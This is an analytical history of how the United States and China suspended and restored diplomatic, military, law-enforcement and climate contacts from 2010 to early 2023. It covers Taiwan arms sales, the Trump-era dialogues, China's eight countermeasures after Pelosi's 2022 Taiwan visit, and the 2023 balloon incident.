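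Economic talks also continued, and in May the two governments held their yearly Strategic and Economic Dialogue in Beijing, with the secretaries of state and the treasury leading the American side. The US Pacific commander, Admiral Robert Willard, attended and heard a Chinese admiral blame the United States for many faults. Gates complained in Singapore that economic and political cooperation had flourished despite the arms sales while military ties had not (Banusiewicz 2010, *Gates Urges Positive U.S.-China Military Relations*).

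China did not visibly carry out its threat to withhold cooperation on international issues. On 9 June, four days after Gates's speech, it voted in the UN Security Council for Resolution 1929, which imposed new sanctions on Iran. Its cooperation on North Korea was less consistent. In December Mullen accused China of "tacit approval" of North Korean belligerence, but the following month Gates credited it with helping to restrain the North. China had its own reasons to protect North Korea, so these disagreements are poor evidence that it was retaliating over Taiwan.

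### Repair before Hu Jintao's state visit

President Hu Jintao was due at the White House on 19 January 2011, which gave Beijing a reason to restore military contacts. In September 2010 the Chinese military said it wanted to resume all exchanges. Michael Schiffer, a Pentagon official, was in Beijing that month to discuss them, though his hosts called the meeting only "working-level". In October Liang met defence ministers from across Asia in Hanoi and invited Gates to China. A few days later the two militaries held their annual maritime safety meeting in Honolulu. Senior defence talks followed in Washington on 10 December.

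Gates finally reached Beijing on 9 January, ten days before Hu's state visit. Kan writes that China invited Gates partly to improve the atmosphere for Hu's trip. Around the time Gates was there, China test-flew its new J-20 fighter. Gates asked Hu about it, and said afterwards that the test had surprised Hu, who assured him it was unrelated to his visit.

Washington made no public promise about Taiwan in return, but it slowed some sales. It held up three smaller commercial sales, mostly radar work, for several months before notifying Congress in August 2010. A State Department official strongly denied any hesitancy. In September the department apparently stopped preparing price data for Taiwan, and Kan thinks officials probably meant to wait until after Hu's visit to announce the F-16 upgrade.

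Chen made his postponed trip to the United States in May 2011. In June Liang became the first Chinese defence minister to attend the Singapore conference. He thanked Gates for his personal efforts to improve military ties, according to the U.S. Air Force, and raised arms sales again, but this time the two men spent far longer discussing future work.

### The F-16 upgrade of September 2011

The third package offered Taiwan better radars and weapons for fighters it already had, but not the 66 new F-16C/Ds that Taiwan's supporters in Congress wanted. China postponed a visit by Willard, a tour by the US Army band, an anti-piracy drill and a medical rescue exercise, but it did not stop the main talks. A delegation from the State Department and the Pentagon went to Beijing three weeks after the notice, and the annual senior defence talks took place there in December.

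In 2012, China restored most of the exchanges it had postponed. The next Pacific commander visited in June, the two navies held an anti-piracy exercise in September, and the army band arrived in October. Liang went to Washington in May, the first Chinese defence minister to do so since 2003.

Timing probably helped. Obama sent the notice after Hu, Chen and Vice President Joe Biden had made their visits, and before the autumn summits. A long freeze would also have been inconvenient for Beijing because China's vice president, Xi Jinping, Hu's expected successor, was due in Washington in February 2012.

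### Did suspending the talks work?

American officials disagreed about how much the lost meetings mattered. Schiffer said in January 2011 that military contact should not be a "reward or favor" or a punishment. Randall Schriver, a former Pentagon and State Department official, wanted fewer contacts. He had argued in 2000 that China was shaping the behaviour of American "ardent suitors" who wanted access to its military. On this view, Beijing lost little by withdrawing meetings because Washington kept asking for them, so Washington should ask less often.

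Gates thought the meetings were worth having even when they went badly. In Singapore, he warned of "a real cost to any absence" of military relations (Minnick, 2010, *At Shangri-La Dialogue, Gates Challenges China To Improve Military Relations*). The Pentagon's annual report to Congress in August 2010, quoted in Stars and Stripes, warned that Beijing's secrecy about its military intentions "increases the potential for misunderstanding and miscalculation". The 2011 report called military contact a critical part of the strategy for shaping China's rise. Chen Zhou, a researcher at the Chinese military's main academy, said in 2011 that trust had to come before openness, whereas Western militaries expected openness to create trust.

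Incidents at sea occurred both when talks were open and when they were suspended, so they do not show that suspensions caused accidents. The harassment of March 2009 began just after talks had resumed. In June 2009, with talks open, a Chinese submarine struck a sonar cable towed by an American destroyer, possibly by accident. American officers complained of several dangerous encounters in 2010, when senior contacts were suspended. Open talks had the modest benefit of making such incidents easier to discuss afterwards. In August 2009 the two sides held a special maritime safety meeting, at which the Chinese complained about American surveillance and the Americans asked for safer conduct, but they did not settle the dispute.

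There is a stronger case that China gave up little by suspending the exchanges. It chose when to stop and when to resume, and in 2009 and 2010 it got American officials to travel to Beijing to ask for talks. But China was less able to wait when Hu needed a successful state visit.

The suspensions mostly failed to prevent arms sales. After the 2008 suspension, Obama sold Taiwan the Black Hawks and the remaining PAC-3 missiles that Bush had held back. After China's stronger response in 2010, *Mullen backs Gates on arms sales to Taiwan* (Stars and Stripes, 2010) reported Mullen as saying that sales would continue despite the loss of military ties, and the F-16 upgrade followed within twenty months. Obama's two packages came to $12.25 billion, almost 80 percent of the total that Bush had notified to Congress in eight years.

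Chinese pressure may have affected the timing and contents of the sales. Taiwan still had neither new F-16s nor a submarine design, and Kan lists no further major sale between September 2011 and October 2014. But Bush had refused to accept the F-16 request since 2006, before this series of suspensions began, and Taiwan's legislature had blocked money for submarines for years. By early 2013 Taiwan also seemed to have stopped pursuing new F-16s. The gap in sales followed the mildest of the three Chinese responses, so it is hard to attribute to the suspension of talks. Several later sales drew no suspension.

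## 2017 to 2020: the first trade war and the dialogues Washington ended

During President Donald Trump's first term, most of the regular talks between the two governments lapsed without either side suspending them. Washington also cut more exchanges than at any time since 1989. China had usually suspended contacts that it could later resume, but several American decisions ended programmes or closed offices outright.

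### The four dialogues of 2017

Trump and President Xi Jinping first met in April 2017 at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate. They agreed on four new dialogues to replace the Obama administration's Strategic and Economic Dialogue. Cabinet members would lead the talks and the two presidents would oversee them, according to the White House. The two governments planned to hold each dialogue every year, as The Diplomat's *Another US-China Dialogue Bites the Dust* (2018) noted, but they held three of the four only once.

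| Dialogue | American leaders | Meetings | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diplomatic and security** | Secretaries of state and defence | 21 June 2017, 9 November 2018 | Lapsed |
| **Economic** | Secretaries of the treasury and commerce | 19 July 2017 | A US official announced its end, then took the statement back; lapsed |
| **Social and cultural** | Secretary of state | 28 September 2017 | Lapsed |
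| **Law enforcement and cybersecurity** | Attorney general and secretary of homeland security | 4 October 2017 | Lapsed |

The economic dialogue failed first. A week after its only round, a contributor to a Carnegie Endowment discussion wrote that the Americans were disappointed that China would not do more to cut steel output. Before the end of the year David Malpass, the Treasury's under secretary for international affairs, called the dialogue "stalled", and Asia Times reported there were no plans to revive it.

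In March 2018 Malpass went further and told a conference in Buenos Aires that he had "discontinued" the economic dialogue because "there wasn't a path back toward a market orientation" in China, Business Standard reported. *U.S. official*, by Mohsin and McKee, reports that hours later he told reporters "I misspoke" and said that Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin still held high-level talks with the Chinese. Even after this retraction, the dialogue never met. The first tariffs aimed specifically at China took effect later, in July 2018, so the trade war cannot have ended the dialogue. The Trump administration probably both gave up on the dialogue and turned to tariffs because it did not think talking had opened China's markets.

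The social and cultural dialogue and the law enforcement dialogue had gone better. Belt and Road Portal's *China, U.S. conclude social, people-to-people talks with substantial results* reports more than 130 outcomes from the social and cultural dialogue. Under that dialogue's action plan, the United States would continue the Fulbright programme, its best-known academic exchange (State Council of China, 2017). Neither dialogue had a second round, and nobody announced why.

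The Congressional Research Service's September 2019 overview, *U.S.-China Relations*, suggests that the meetings were missed because of vacancies in senior American posts and rising tension. Turnover affected the diplomatic and security dialogue. Of the four men who led its first round, only Defense Secretary Jim Mattis was still in the same job by October 2018. Secretary of State Rex Tillerson had left, one Chinese co-leader had been promoted, and the other had been purged.

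### Two quarrels in September 2018

Washington put a 25 percent tariff on $34 billion of Chinese imports on 6 July 2018 and on another $16 billion on 23 August, and each time China taxed the same value of American goods. On 24 September Washington added a 10 percent tariff on another $200 billion. China bought too little from the United States to match that, so it taxed $60 billion of goods at 5 to 10 percent. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the same imbalance helps explain why China relied mostly on other measures, such as export controls, when Trump raised tariffs again in 2025.

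In the days before the September tariffs took effect, Beijing broke off trade talks and military talks almost together. It broke off the military talks because Washington had imposed sanctions on a department of the Chinese military in a separate dispute about Russia. The Diplomat mistakenly called these sanctions "tariffs" in a report that October.

On 20 September the State Department sanctioned the Equipment Development Department, which buys weapons for China's armed forces, and its director, Li Shangfu. China had bought ten Su-35 fighters and equipment for the S-400 air defence system from Russia. The purchases breached an American law meant to punish Moscow for interfering in the 2016 US election (The Moscow Times, *U.S. Sanctions China for Buying Russian Fighter Jets, Missiles*, 2018).

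Two days later, China's defence ministry recalled the navy commander, Vice-Admiral Shen Jinlong, from a symposium in the United States and postponed talks between the two militaries' joint staffs that were due to open in Beijing on 25 September. The ministry tied both steps to the sanctions, Zhang reported in China Daily (*US is to blame for deterioration of Sino-US military relations*, 2018). It also threatened further measures if Washington did not lift them, Delaney wrote in the South China Morning Post. As in 1995, China spoke of postponing the talks but gave no new date, so they count as suspended. Washington kept the sanctions. Li later became defence minister, and China was still citing the sanctions on him in 2023.

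The Congressional Research Service says a US arms sale to Taiwan was also part of the reason China halted the joint staff talks. But the State Department announced that sale on 24 September, two days after the Chinese ministry acted. The sale more plausibly explains China's next step, which was to refuse a US Navy ship permission to visit Hong Kong.

Trade was the main reason for calling off the trade talks. China had planned to send Vice-Premier Liu He and a mid-level delegation to Washington in the last week of September. People familiar with the decision told Bloomberg that the sanctions had contributed to it, alongside the new tariffs (Time, *China Scraps Trade Talks as New U.S. Tariffs Loom*, 2018). Shi Yinhong, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, said that going ahead after both measures would have been "asking for an insult". On 25 September China's deputy trade negotiator,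 Wang Shouwen, asked how anyone could negotiate with "a knife on your neck", but he did not rule out more talks (CNN, 2018). Refusing to discuss trade because of tariffs is not issue linkage, since both concern trade. In both cases, only the sanctions carried a dispute from one subject to another.

### The missing October meeting

The second round of the diplomatic and security dialogue was due in Beijing in mid-October but was called off, and the two governments disagreed about who was responsible. A senior American official told Reuters that China had cancelled. China's foreign ministry called this a distortion and said Washington had asked for the delay, according to South China Morning Post's *China calls US 'irresponsible' for suggesting Beijing cancelled security talks*. Sinocism (2018), a newsletter on Chinese politics, reported hearing that Beijing, angry over the sanctions, had made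 the meeting pointless by saying that Defence Minister Wei Fenghe would be unavailable. If that is right, both official accounts could be technically true, because Washington may have asked to postpone the meeting after Beijing had made it pointless.

Pennington (2018), in *U.S., China hold security talks amid trade tensions*, noted that the delay also followed the Taiwan arms sale and a near-collision between a Chinese destroyer and the USS *Decatur* in the South China Sea in late September. With so many grievances in two weeks, nobody outside the two governments can say how much each one contributed to the delay.

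The meeting took place in Washington on 9 November, three weeks before Trump and Xi were to meet at a G20 summit in Argentina. The analyst Yun Sun told Pennington that Beijing was in "damage control mode" and wanted above all to stabilise relations. Hu Jintao's planned visit in 2011 had similarly prompted China to restore military contacts. This time the improvement was brief, since the dialogue did not meet in 2019.

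### What survived the tariffs

The 1979 agreement under which the two governments cooperated on science expired on 26 August 2018, in the middle of the tariff rounds, but they extended it for five years. The published text, U.S. Department of State's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018), carries signatures from 17 and 22 September. China recalled its navy commander on the second of those dates. The extension also revised the agreement's intellectual property annex. Chinese treatment of American intellectual property was the official ground for the tariffs, so the revision may have made it easier for Washington to sign.

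Military contact also continued. The Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the maritime safety talks were held in 2018, and Mattis and Wei met three times that year. But the Pentagon counted 30 exchanges with the Chinese military in 2016 and planned only 12 for 2019. The Congressional Research Service links this period to a change in American aims, from building trust to reducing risk. The tariffs probably explain only a small part of the decline, since the Pentagon had less reason to hold exchanges once it wanted less from them.

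The most substantial new cooperation came out of the trade war. In Buenos Aires on 1 December 2018, Trump agreed to postpone a planned tariff increase while negotiators tried to reach a deal, and Xi agreed to control all forms of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. Chinese chemists had got around earlier bans by slightly altering the molecule, and controlling the whole class of drugs made those altered versions illegal too. China's new rules took effect on 1 May 2019. Trade negotiations broke down later that month and Washington raised its tariffs, but China kept the rules in place.

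Trump still linked the fentanyl commitment to trade. When he announced another round of tariffs on 1 August 2019, he complained that Xi had promised to stop sales of fentanyl to the United States and had not done so. However, a May 2020 White House strategy paper on China, republished by the USC US-China Institute, listed the commitment among the administration's achievements and said American officials were working with Chinese authorities to stem the flow.

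Even the trade talks lasted. Negotiators had held twelve rounds by the end of July 2019, and Trump signed a first-stage agreement with China in January 2020. Tariffs repeatedly interrupted the talks, but they also gave each side a reason to keep negotiating, because each wanted the other's tariffs removed.

### RIMPAC and the South China Sea

In late May 2018, before the first tariffs on China took effect, the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to RIMPAC, a large, biennial US-led naval exercise in the Pacific. China had taken part in 2014 and 2016. Washington said it withdrew the invitation because China kept militarising its outposts in the South China Sea, where it had built artificial islands on disputed reefs. Foreign Minister Wang Yi, who was visiting Washington, called the decision unconstructive.

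Supporters of the decision saw no reason to reward China with a place in the exercise. Opponents argued that taking part gave Chinese officers practice in working safely with other navies, and that losing the invitation was too small a penalty to make China give up its bases. The weapons stayed on the islands, which supports the second argument.

That summer Congress barred China from future exercises until the defence secretary could certify that it had stopped building up reefs, removed its weapons from them and spent four years acting to stabilise the region. As with the arms ban after 1989, a president could no longer reverse the exclusion just by changing his mind. China did not take part in 2020, 2022 or 2024.

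### The cutoffs of 2020

By 2020 the Trump administration doubted the value of most exchanges with China. Its strategy paper that May said Washington saw no value in engaging with Beijing for "symbolism and pageantry" and would not cater to Chinese demands for the right "conditions" for dialogue. But the administration also promised to keep channels open for managing crises, and said it expected China to do the same. This approach treated cultural exchanges as expendable but protected military hotlines. China had usually done nearly the opposite, cutting military contacts first and leaving trade and culture alone.

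Some Americans thought the administration underrated ordinary dialogue. In *Engagement Revisited*, Barron, Daniels and colleagues audited the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, which Trump had replaced in 2017, and concluded that the United States had benefited significantly from it. Two organisations that favour diplomacy, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy and the American Friends Service Committee, arranged the audit, so its conclusion warrants some caution, but the administration published no comparable audit.

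In a speech on 9 July 2020, *The Right Direction in China-US Relations*, Wang Yi said China was ready to restart dialogues "at all levels and in all areas". He also suggested that the two governments draw up a list of subjects for cooperation that would be "immune to the impact of other issues". This would have ruled out the kind of linkage China had used with the joint staff talks two years earlier. Wang took the opposite position in September 2021, when he told John Kerry that climate cooperation was an oasis that could not survive surrounded by desert. China seems to have favoured keeping subjects separate when Washington was the side ending cooperation.

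Five days after Wang's speech, Trump issued an executive order ending future Fulbright exchanges with China and Hong Kong in both directions. The order was a response to the national security law that Beijing had imposed on Hong Kong, which Trump treated as the end of the territory's autonomy. He did not explain in the order how Fulbright was connected to the law. Former Fulbright scholars objected that the programme had trained many of America's own China specialists. Ending it also closed a route to American universities for students in Hong Kong, whose freedoms the order was meant to defend.

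On 21 July 2020 the State Department gave China 72 hours to close its consulate in Houston. It said the closure would protect American intellectual property and Americans' private information, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called the consulate a hub of spying. China denied the spying charge and on 24 July ordered the United States to close its consulate in Chengdu, accusing staff there of interfering in Chinese affairs. Critics in the United States said China's consulate in San Francisco, close to Silicon Valley, was a more obvious base for stealing technology, and suspected that Trump wanted to look tough before the November election. The spying charge could still be true, since China could spy from more than one consulate.

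Washington also lost its main post for following events in Tibet in the exchange, the consulate in Chengdu. The consulate allowed a kind of contact that video calls between ministers cannot replace. In 2012, a vice-mayor of Chongqing fled there and is believed to have told the Americans about wrongdoing by his boss, Bo Xilai, then one of China's most powerful politicians.

The last cutoff came on 4 December 2020, when Pompeo ended five exchange programmes under which the Chinese government paid for Americans, including officials, to visit China and Hong Kong. Pompeo called them propaganda tools that gave visitors access to Communist Party officials rather than to ordinary Chinese people. The administration also complained about reciprocity, because China routinely kept American diplomats out of cultural centres that the State Department funded at Chinese universities. But congressional staff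 and other officials could discount the propaganda, and without the visits some of them would make decisions about China without ever having been there.

President Joe Biden left office in January 2025 without restoring the Fulbright exchanges, and both consulates were still closed. It is less clear what later happened to the five travel programmes. China had suspended the joint staff talks in September 2018 over US sanctions, but the two militaries put the talks back on their schedule for 2019 even though Washington had not lifted the sanctions.

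## 2022: Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the eight countermeasures

In August 2022 China responded to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan by halting eight kinds of contact with the United States in one day. In earlier disputes it had mostly cut military and security talks. This time it also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and crime, which were unrelated to Taiwan.

### From the first reports to the missiles

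On 7 April 2022, the Japanese broadcaster Fuji News Network reported that Nancy Pelosi planned to visit Taiwan, but she then caught COVID-19 and postponed the trip. On 19 July the Financial Times reported that she might go in August, and the next day President Joe Biden told reporters that the US military thought this was "not a good idea right now". Beijing threatened "resolute and forceful measures" if she went. OPB's *Biden and China's Xi discuss tensions over Taiwan* (2022) noted that Biden also had to avoid appearing to give in to China, because politicians in both parties were urging Pelosi not to back down.

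Biden and Xi Jinping spoke by telephone for more than two hours on 28 July. According to the Chinese account, Xi said of Taiwan that "those who play with fire will perish by it". In the White House's *Background Press Call on President Biden's Call with President Xi Jinping* (2022), a senior American official said that the presidents had also discussed working together on climate change, health security and drugs, and that their staffs would arrange a face-to-face meeting. Eight days after the call, China suspended cooperation on two of those three subjects.

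The White House argued that Biden could not forbid the trip because Congress is a separate branch of government. John Kirby, the spokesman for the National Security Council, said on 1 August that security officials had briefed Pelosi but that Biden had not spoken to her directly about going. At the same briefing (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2022), Kirby said China might respond with missile launches near Taiwan, large air operations, flights across the median line of the Taiwan Strait, and new legal claims. He did not mention an end to talks. According to China Daily, the Chinese embassy later said it had given Washington early warning of "major disruptions to China-US exchange and cooperation".

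Pelosi landed in Taipei late on 2 August. She was the first Speaker to visit since Newt Gingrich in 1997. The next day she met President Tsai Ing-wen, spoke at the legislature and left for South Korea.

China held large military exercises in six areas around Taiwan for about a week from 4 August. Kirby told White House reporters that China had fired an estimated 11 ballistic missiles, which landed north-east, east and south-east of the island. Japan said that five had landed in its exclusive economic zone, where it claims sole rights to fish and drill. Hua Chunying, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, replied that the two countries had never agreed a boundary there, so no such Japanese zone existed. On 5 August China sent 68 military aircraft and 13 warships into the strait, according to Defense One's *In 'Irresponsible Act,' China Trims Defense Communications with US*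 (2022).

The American military response was milder than in 1996, when President Bill Clinton sent two carrier groups. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told one carrier group already in the region to stay longer than planned. The United States also postponed a test of its Minuteman III nuclear missile to reduce the risk that China would misread it. PBS's *China cuts off vital US contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit* reported that the White House summoned the Chinese ambassador, Qin Gang, late on 4 August to protest against the exercises.

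### The eight measures

The next day China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its countermeasures as eight numbered lines, with no detail about any of them. It announced sanctions on Pelosi separately.

| Measure | What the channel had been doing | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Theatre commanders' talks (cancelled)** | Very little, because Chinese commanders had not accepted American requests to meet | A telephone call, according to the Chinese text |
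| **2. Defense Policy Coordination Talks (cancelled)** | Yearly talks between the defence ministries, recently about managing crises | The next round |
| **3. Maritime safety talks (cancelled)** | Yearly meetings on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air | The next meeting |
| **4. Return of illegal migrants (suspended)** | Sending home people with no right to stay | The ministry did not specify |
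| **5. Legal assistance in criminal matters (suspended)** | Helping the other country's prosecutors, for example with evidence | The ministry did not specify |
| **6. Work against transnational crime (suspended)** | Police cooperation on cases that crossed borders | The ministry did not specify |
| **7. Counternarcotics (suspended)** | Sharing tips about traffickers, tracing chemicals, discussing new controls | Talks on American requests |
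| **8. Climate talks (suspended)** | Preparing to carry out two joint statements from 2021 | Formal talks between the envoys, for just over three months |

The first measure had little effect on the Americans because the channel hardly existed. Admiral John Aquilino, who had commanded US forces in the Pacific since 2021, later told Congress that he had a standing request to meet the commanders of China's eastern and southern theatres. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Shows 'Concerning Lack of Interest' in Talks, DOD Says* reported that they had never accepted. The ministry's English notice refers to a "talk" between commanders, but the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW* (2022) translates it as a phone call.

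The two countries had held the other two sets of military talks regularly. China had never before called off the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, which began in 2005, according to South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi's Taiwan trip*. The maritime safety talks did not take place in 2020, after a dispute over the agenda. Washington accused China of not honouring the agreement, and China accused Washington of trying to force a meeting before the agenda was settled. The two sides met again in 2021.

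*US, China Trade Accusations Over Beijing's Military Action Around Taiwan* (Xue, 2022) reported that Jacob Stokes, a security analyst in Washington, thought these lower-level meetings were fairly scripted but better at building understanding over time. On that view, China had given up a slow way of preventing accidents but kept the means of dealing with one after it happened.

But those means did not work that week either. On 5 August Kirby said he believed senior officers could still talk if they needed to. The same day, Politico reported that top Chinese military officials had not returned calls from Austin and from General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. China's defence ministry did not confirm the report, but complained that the United States was "creating a crisis" while saying it wanted to manage one, according to South China Morning Post's *China 'justified'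 in cancelling defence talks with US*. The direct lines between the defence ministers and between the chiefs of staff still existed, as did 2014 agreements on notifying each other of major operations and on safe behaviour at sea and in the air. But a direct line is of little use in a crisis if one side does not answer it. Rear Admiral Mike Studeman of the US Navy explained the silence much as Yun Sun and Colin Kahl did, as an attempt to make American forces more cautious, Breaking Defense reported.

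### Drugs and law enforcement

Earlier cooperation on drugs had produced results. After China put all forms of fentanyl under legal control in May 2019, direct shipments to the United States fell "to almost zero", a White House drug policy adviser, Kemp Chester, told the Senate in July 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2022) quotes this testimony and describes two joint investigations that led Chinese courts to sentence traffickers in 2019 and 2021. American officials had supplied the tip for the first investigation in 2017. China had also let the US Drug Enforcement Administration open more offices in the country.

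The traffickers adapted, with Mexican gangs taking over most of the production and using ingredients from China that were often legal to make and export. Washington therefore wanted different help from Beijing. It asked China to work with it on a list of unregulated chemicals, label chemical shipments properly and make sellers check who their customers were. Synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl and related drugs, may have killed almost 73,000 Americans in the year to June 2022.

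When China formally suspended counternarcotics cooperation over Pelosi's visit, it had already been withdrawing its help for two years because of a dispute over human rights. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to an institute under China's Ministry of Public Security, accusing the institute of involvement in abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. China said the restrictions also hampered its national drug laboratory, and the Chinese embassy said in 2021 that they had "greatly affected China's goodwill" to help the United States against drugs.

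It is hard to say how much the suspension of anti-drug cooperation changed. Rahul Gupta, the White House's drug policy director, said Beijing had used the visit as a "pretext to step back from cooperation" and that American requests had stalled, according to South China Morning Post's *White House confirms China has stopped anti-drug cooperation*. But Vanda Felbab-Brown, a Brookings researcher on organised crime, told Congress in March 2023 that Chinese cooperation had never been high and had fallen substantially since 2020, in testimony published as Brookings' *China's role in the fentanyl crisis*. The suspension probably did more to end the remaining hope of progress than to end working cooperation. China kept its 2019 controls, and the Congressional Research Service still judged in December 2022 that direct shipments had largely stopped.

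Less is public about the other three law-enforcement measures. They overlapped with the drug work, since joint investigations of traffickers are also cooperation against transnational crime. Here too, the Americans had been dissatisfied for some time. In its 2022 narcotics report, the State Department complained that China did not cooperate enough on financial investigations or respond adequately to requests for information. Some Chinese citizens indicted in the United States for trafficking fentanyl also remained at large.

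### What China left alone

China had recalled its ambassador in 1995, but in 2022 Qin stayed in Washington, and the American ambassador, Nicholas Burns, stayed in Beijing. None of the eight measures concerned trade, although Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and Vice-Premier Liu He had met virtually a month before the visit. China also left out health security, which the White House had named alongside climate after the call on 28 July.

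Preparations for a meeting between the presidents continued too. On a press call on 12 August, Kurt Campbell, Biden's coordinator for Asia, confirmed that the two leaders had agreed that their staffs would work out the details, but he had no time or place to announce (American Presidency Project, *On-the-Record Press Call by Kurt Campbell*, 2022). One journalist on the call cited a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials were planning for Xi to attend the G20 summit in Bali that November. Another asked whether China had secretly cut off talks on other subjects, such as North Korea. Campbell would neither confirm nor deny it.

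### Why these channels

On 10 August, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin explained the official reasoning. He said that China builds its relations with other countries on the "one-China principle", its position that Taiwan is part of China. He argued that Pelosi had damaged that foundation, so cooperation that rested on it would suffer. He added that China had objected through many channels for four months, so Washington had no reason to be surprised. His remarks appear in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on August 10, 2022* (2022).

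Wang also said this visit mattered more than those of other members of Congress because Pelosi was the third-ranking figure in American politics, had flown in on a military aircraft and had called the trip official. He accused the US government of "connivance and support". The charge had some basis, since the administration protected Pelosi during the trip, although Biden had been unenthusiastic about it and Kirby had said that Speakers usually travel on military aircraft.

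This reasoning explains why Beijing wanted to punish Washington, but not why it chose climate and drugs over trade. Wu's explanation for the military cuts, that Washington wanted those talks more, probably applies here too. The senior American official who described the July call began with climate, health and drugs, as things the two countries needed to work on together despite their disputes. Beijing maintained that China had no fentanyl problem and was acting purely to help the United States. If so, withdrawing the help would do China almost no harm. *Both Domestic and Global Remedies Needed for the US Fentanyl Crisis* (Han, 2023), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, made almost the same point when it predicted that the United States would "bear the brunt" of the damage.

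Trade was different because China wanted it too. Xi had raised economic coordination on the July call, and a wider break in relations would have hurt China's exporters. Xi would also benefit from a meeting with Biden. In 2010, China had threatened to withhold cooperation on major international issues over an arms sale, but had not visibly done so. In 2022 it carried out that kind of threat, but only on subjects where it expected to lose little.

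China was punishing the executive branch for something the Speaker of the House had done, and it could not reverse a visit that was already over. At most, the measures could make a future president try harder to dissuade a future Speaker from making a similar trip. They did not make Biden more cautious about Taiwan in the short term. A week after the announcement, Campbell said the United States would keep sending ships and aircraft through the strait and would soon announce a plan for trade negotiations with Taiwan.

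### Kerry's objection

According to E&E News, John Kerry, the US climate envoy, called the suspension of climate talks "disappointing and misguided" and, like Blinken, said it punished the world, especially developing countries, rather than the United States. He also argued that no country should hold back progress on "existential transnational issues" because of a bilateral dispute. China suspended the talks less than 100 days before COP27, the annual UN climate conference, according to Inquirer's *U.S.-China diplomatic breakdown clouds outlook for global climate progress*. John Podesta, who had advised President Barack Obama on climate, thought other countries would still try to make progress but would find the negotiations much harder without serious dialogue between the two largest emitters.

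Kerry's Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, agreed that the talks had been going well. He told China Daily that the two governments had been about to start carrying out their 2021 joint statements when Pelosi's visit forced China to stop (Hou, 2022, *US responsible for climate talks halt, envoy says*). In response to Kerry's charge that China was punishing the world, Xie said the United States had done so by rejecting the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, leaving the Paris Agreement in 2020 and imposing sanctions on Chinese solar companies. He added that developed countries had failed to provide the $100 billion a year they had promised poorer ones by 2020.

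Those complaints gave China reason to doubt American reliability, but they do not show that stopping the talks would help anyone. Xie gave a better answer when he said China would keep its own emissions targets and continue working through multilateral talks, where it still dealt with the Americans. Beijing also told Blinken that it would continue with the multilateral talks.

Kerry's objection also shows why suspending climate cooperation is a poor way to hurt Washington in particular. Slower progress harms nearly every country, including China, and much of the damage arrives decades later. The suspension could still hurt the Biden administration politically, because it defeated Kerry's effort to keep climate separate from other disputes.

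### The climate talks reopen at Bali

The envoys never entirely stopped talking. At the end of August, Kerry praised China's climate efforts and asked to restart talks, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Envoy John Kerry Seeks Restart to US Emissions Talks With China*. He and Xie had informal exchanges during the autumn, but Kerry said in October that only Biden and Xi could restart formal talks, E&E News' *Biden's thaw with China could shape the climate talks* reported. The two envoys met at least three times in the first few days of COP27 in Egypt that November, partly on the sidelines of the main hall, a person familiar with the discussions told Bearak and Friedman (*After Months of Silence, Chinese and U.S. Climate Envoys Briefly Speak*, 2022). Kerry still insisted that these meetings were not negotiations.

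Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November, their first in-person meeting since Biden took office. They agreed to "empower key senior officials" to maintain communication and deepen their work on climate change and other subjects, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022). Two days later, Kerry confirmed in Egypt that formal talks had resumed, as National Observer's *Ministers push climate talks* (2022) reported. On 19 November, Xie called the talks "very constructive", according to AFP's *China's climate envoy praises constructive US talks* (2022).

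The freeze lasted 101 days, from the ministry's notice to the meeting in Bali. It delayed work on the joint statements, and the envoys lost most of their preparation time before COP27. But the presidents reopened the talks during the conference, and Kerry and Xie could restart quickly because they had stayed in touch. China had also continued preparations for the presidents' meeting, where Xi could end the suspension, so it never had to make a separate concession to Kerry.

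The Bali meeting reopened only some of the suspended cooperation. Biden's list of areas for cooperation covered climate, the world economy, health and food, but left out drugs, which the two presidents had discussed in July. In September, Qin had appeared to rule out the customer checks that Washington wanted on chemical sales, telling Newsweek that they went far beyond UN requirements. By December, China had still not reported controlling three fentanyl ingredients that UN members had agreed in March to restrict. Some practical contact remained possible because the Drug Enforcement Administration kept its offices in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Hong Kong.

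Only top-level contact between the militaries resumed that year. Austin met the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia on 22 November, but the three cancelled channels were still closed at the end of the year. China did not agree to reopen the military and counternarcotics channels until Biden and Xi met again in November 2023.

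## 2023: the balloon, the postponed Blinken trip and the Woodside summit

In Bali in November 2022, Biden and Xi agreed that Antony Blinken would go to Beijing for follow-up talks, the first visit by a US secretary of state since 2018. In February 2023, hours before he was due to leave, Blinken postponed the trip because a Chinese balloon was crossing the United States. Seven of the eight kinds of contact that China had halted over Pelosi's visit were still suspended.

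### Eight days over North America

- **28 January:** American forces detected the balloon as it entered US airspace near the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska. It drifted over Alaska and Canada and crossed back into the United States over Idaho on 31 January.
- **1 February:** Biden authorised the military to shoot it down as soon as it could do so without endangering people below, according to Garamone (2023), in *F-22 Safely Shoots Down Chinese Spy Balloon Off South Carolina Coast*. Commanders judged that falling debris was too dangerous over land. The same day, people in Billings, Montana, photographed the balloon.
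- **2 February:** After the pictures appeared in the press, the Pentagon disclosed that it was tracking a Chinese surveillance balloon. A senior defence official said it was flying over sensitive sites to collect information, Baldor (2023) reported. Montana has one of the country's three fields of nuclear missile silos.
- **3 February:** Blinken postponed his trip.
- **4 February:** An F-22 fighter hit the balloon with one missile about six miles off South Carolina. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then tried to call the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, who refused to speak to him.

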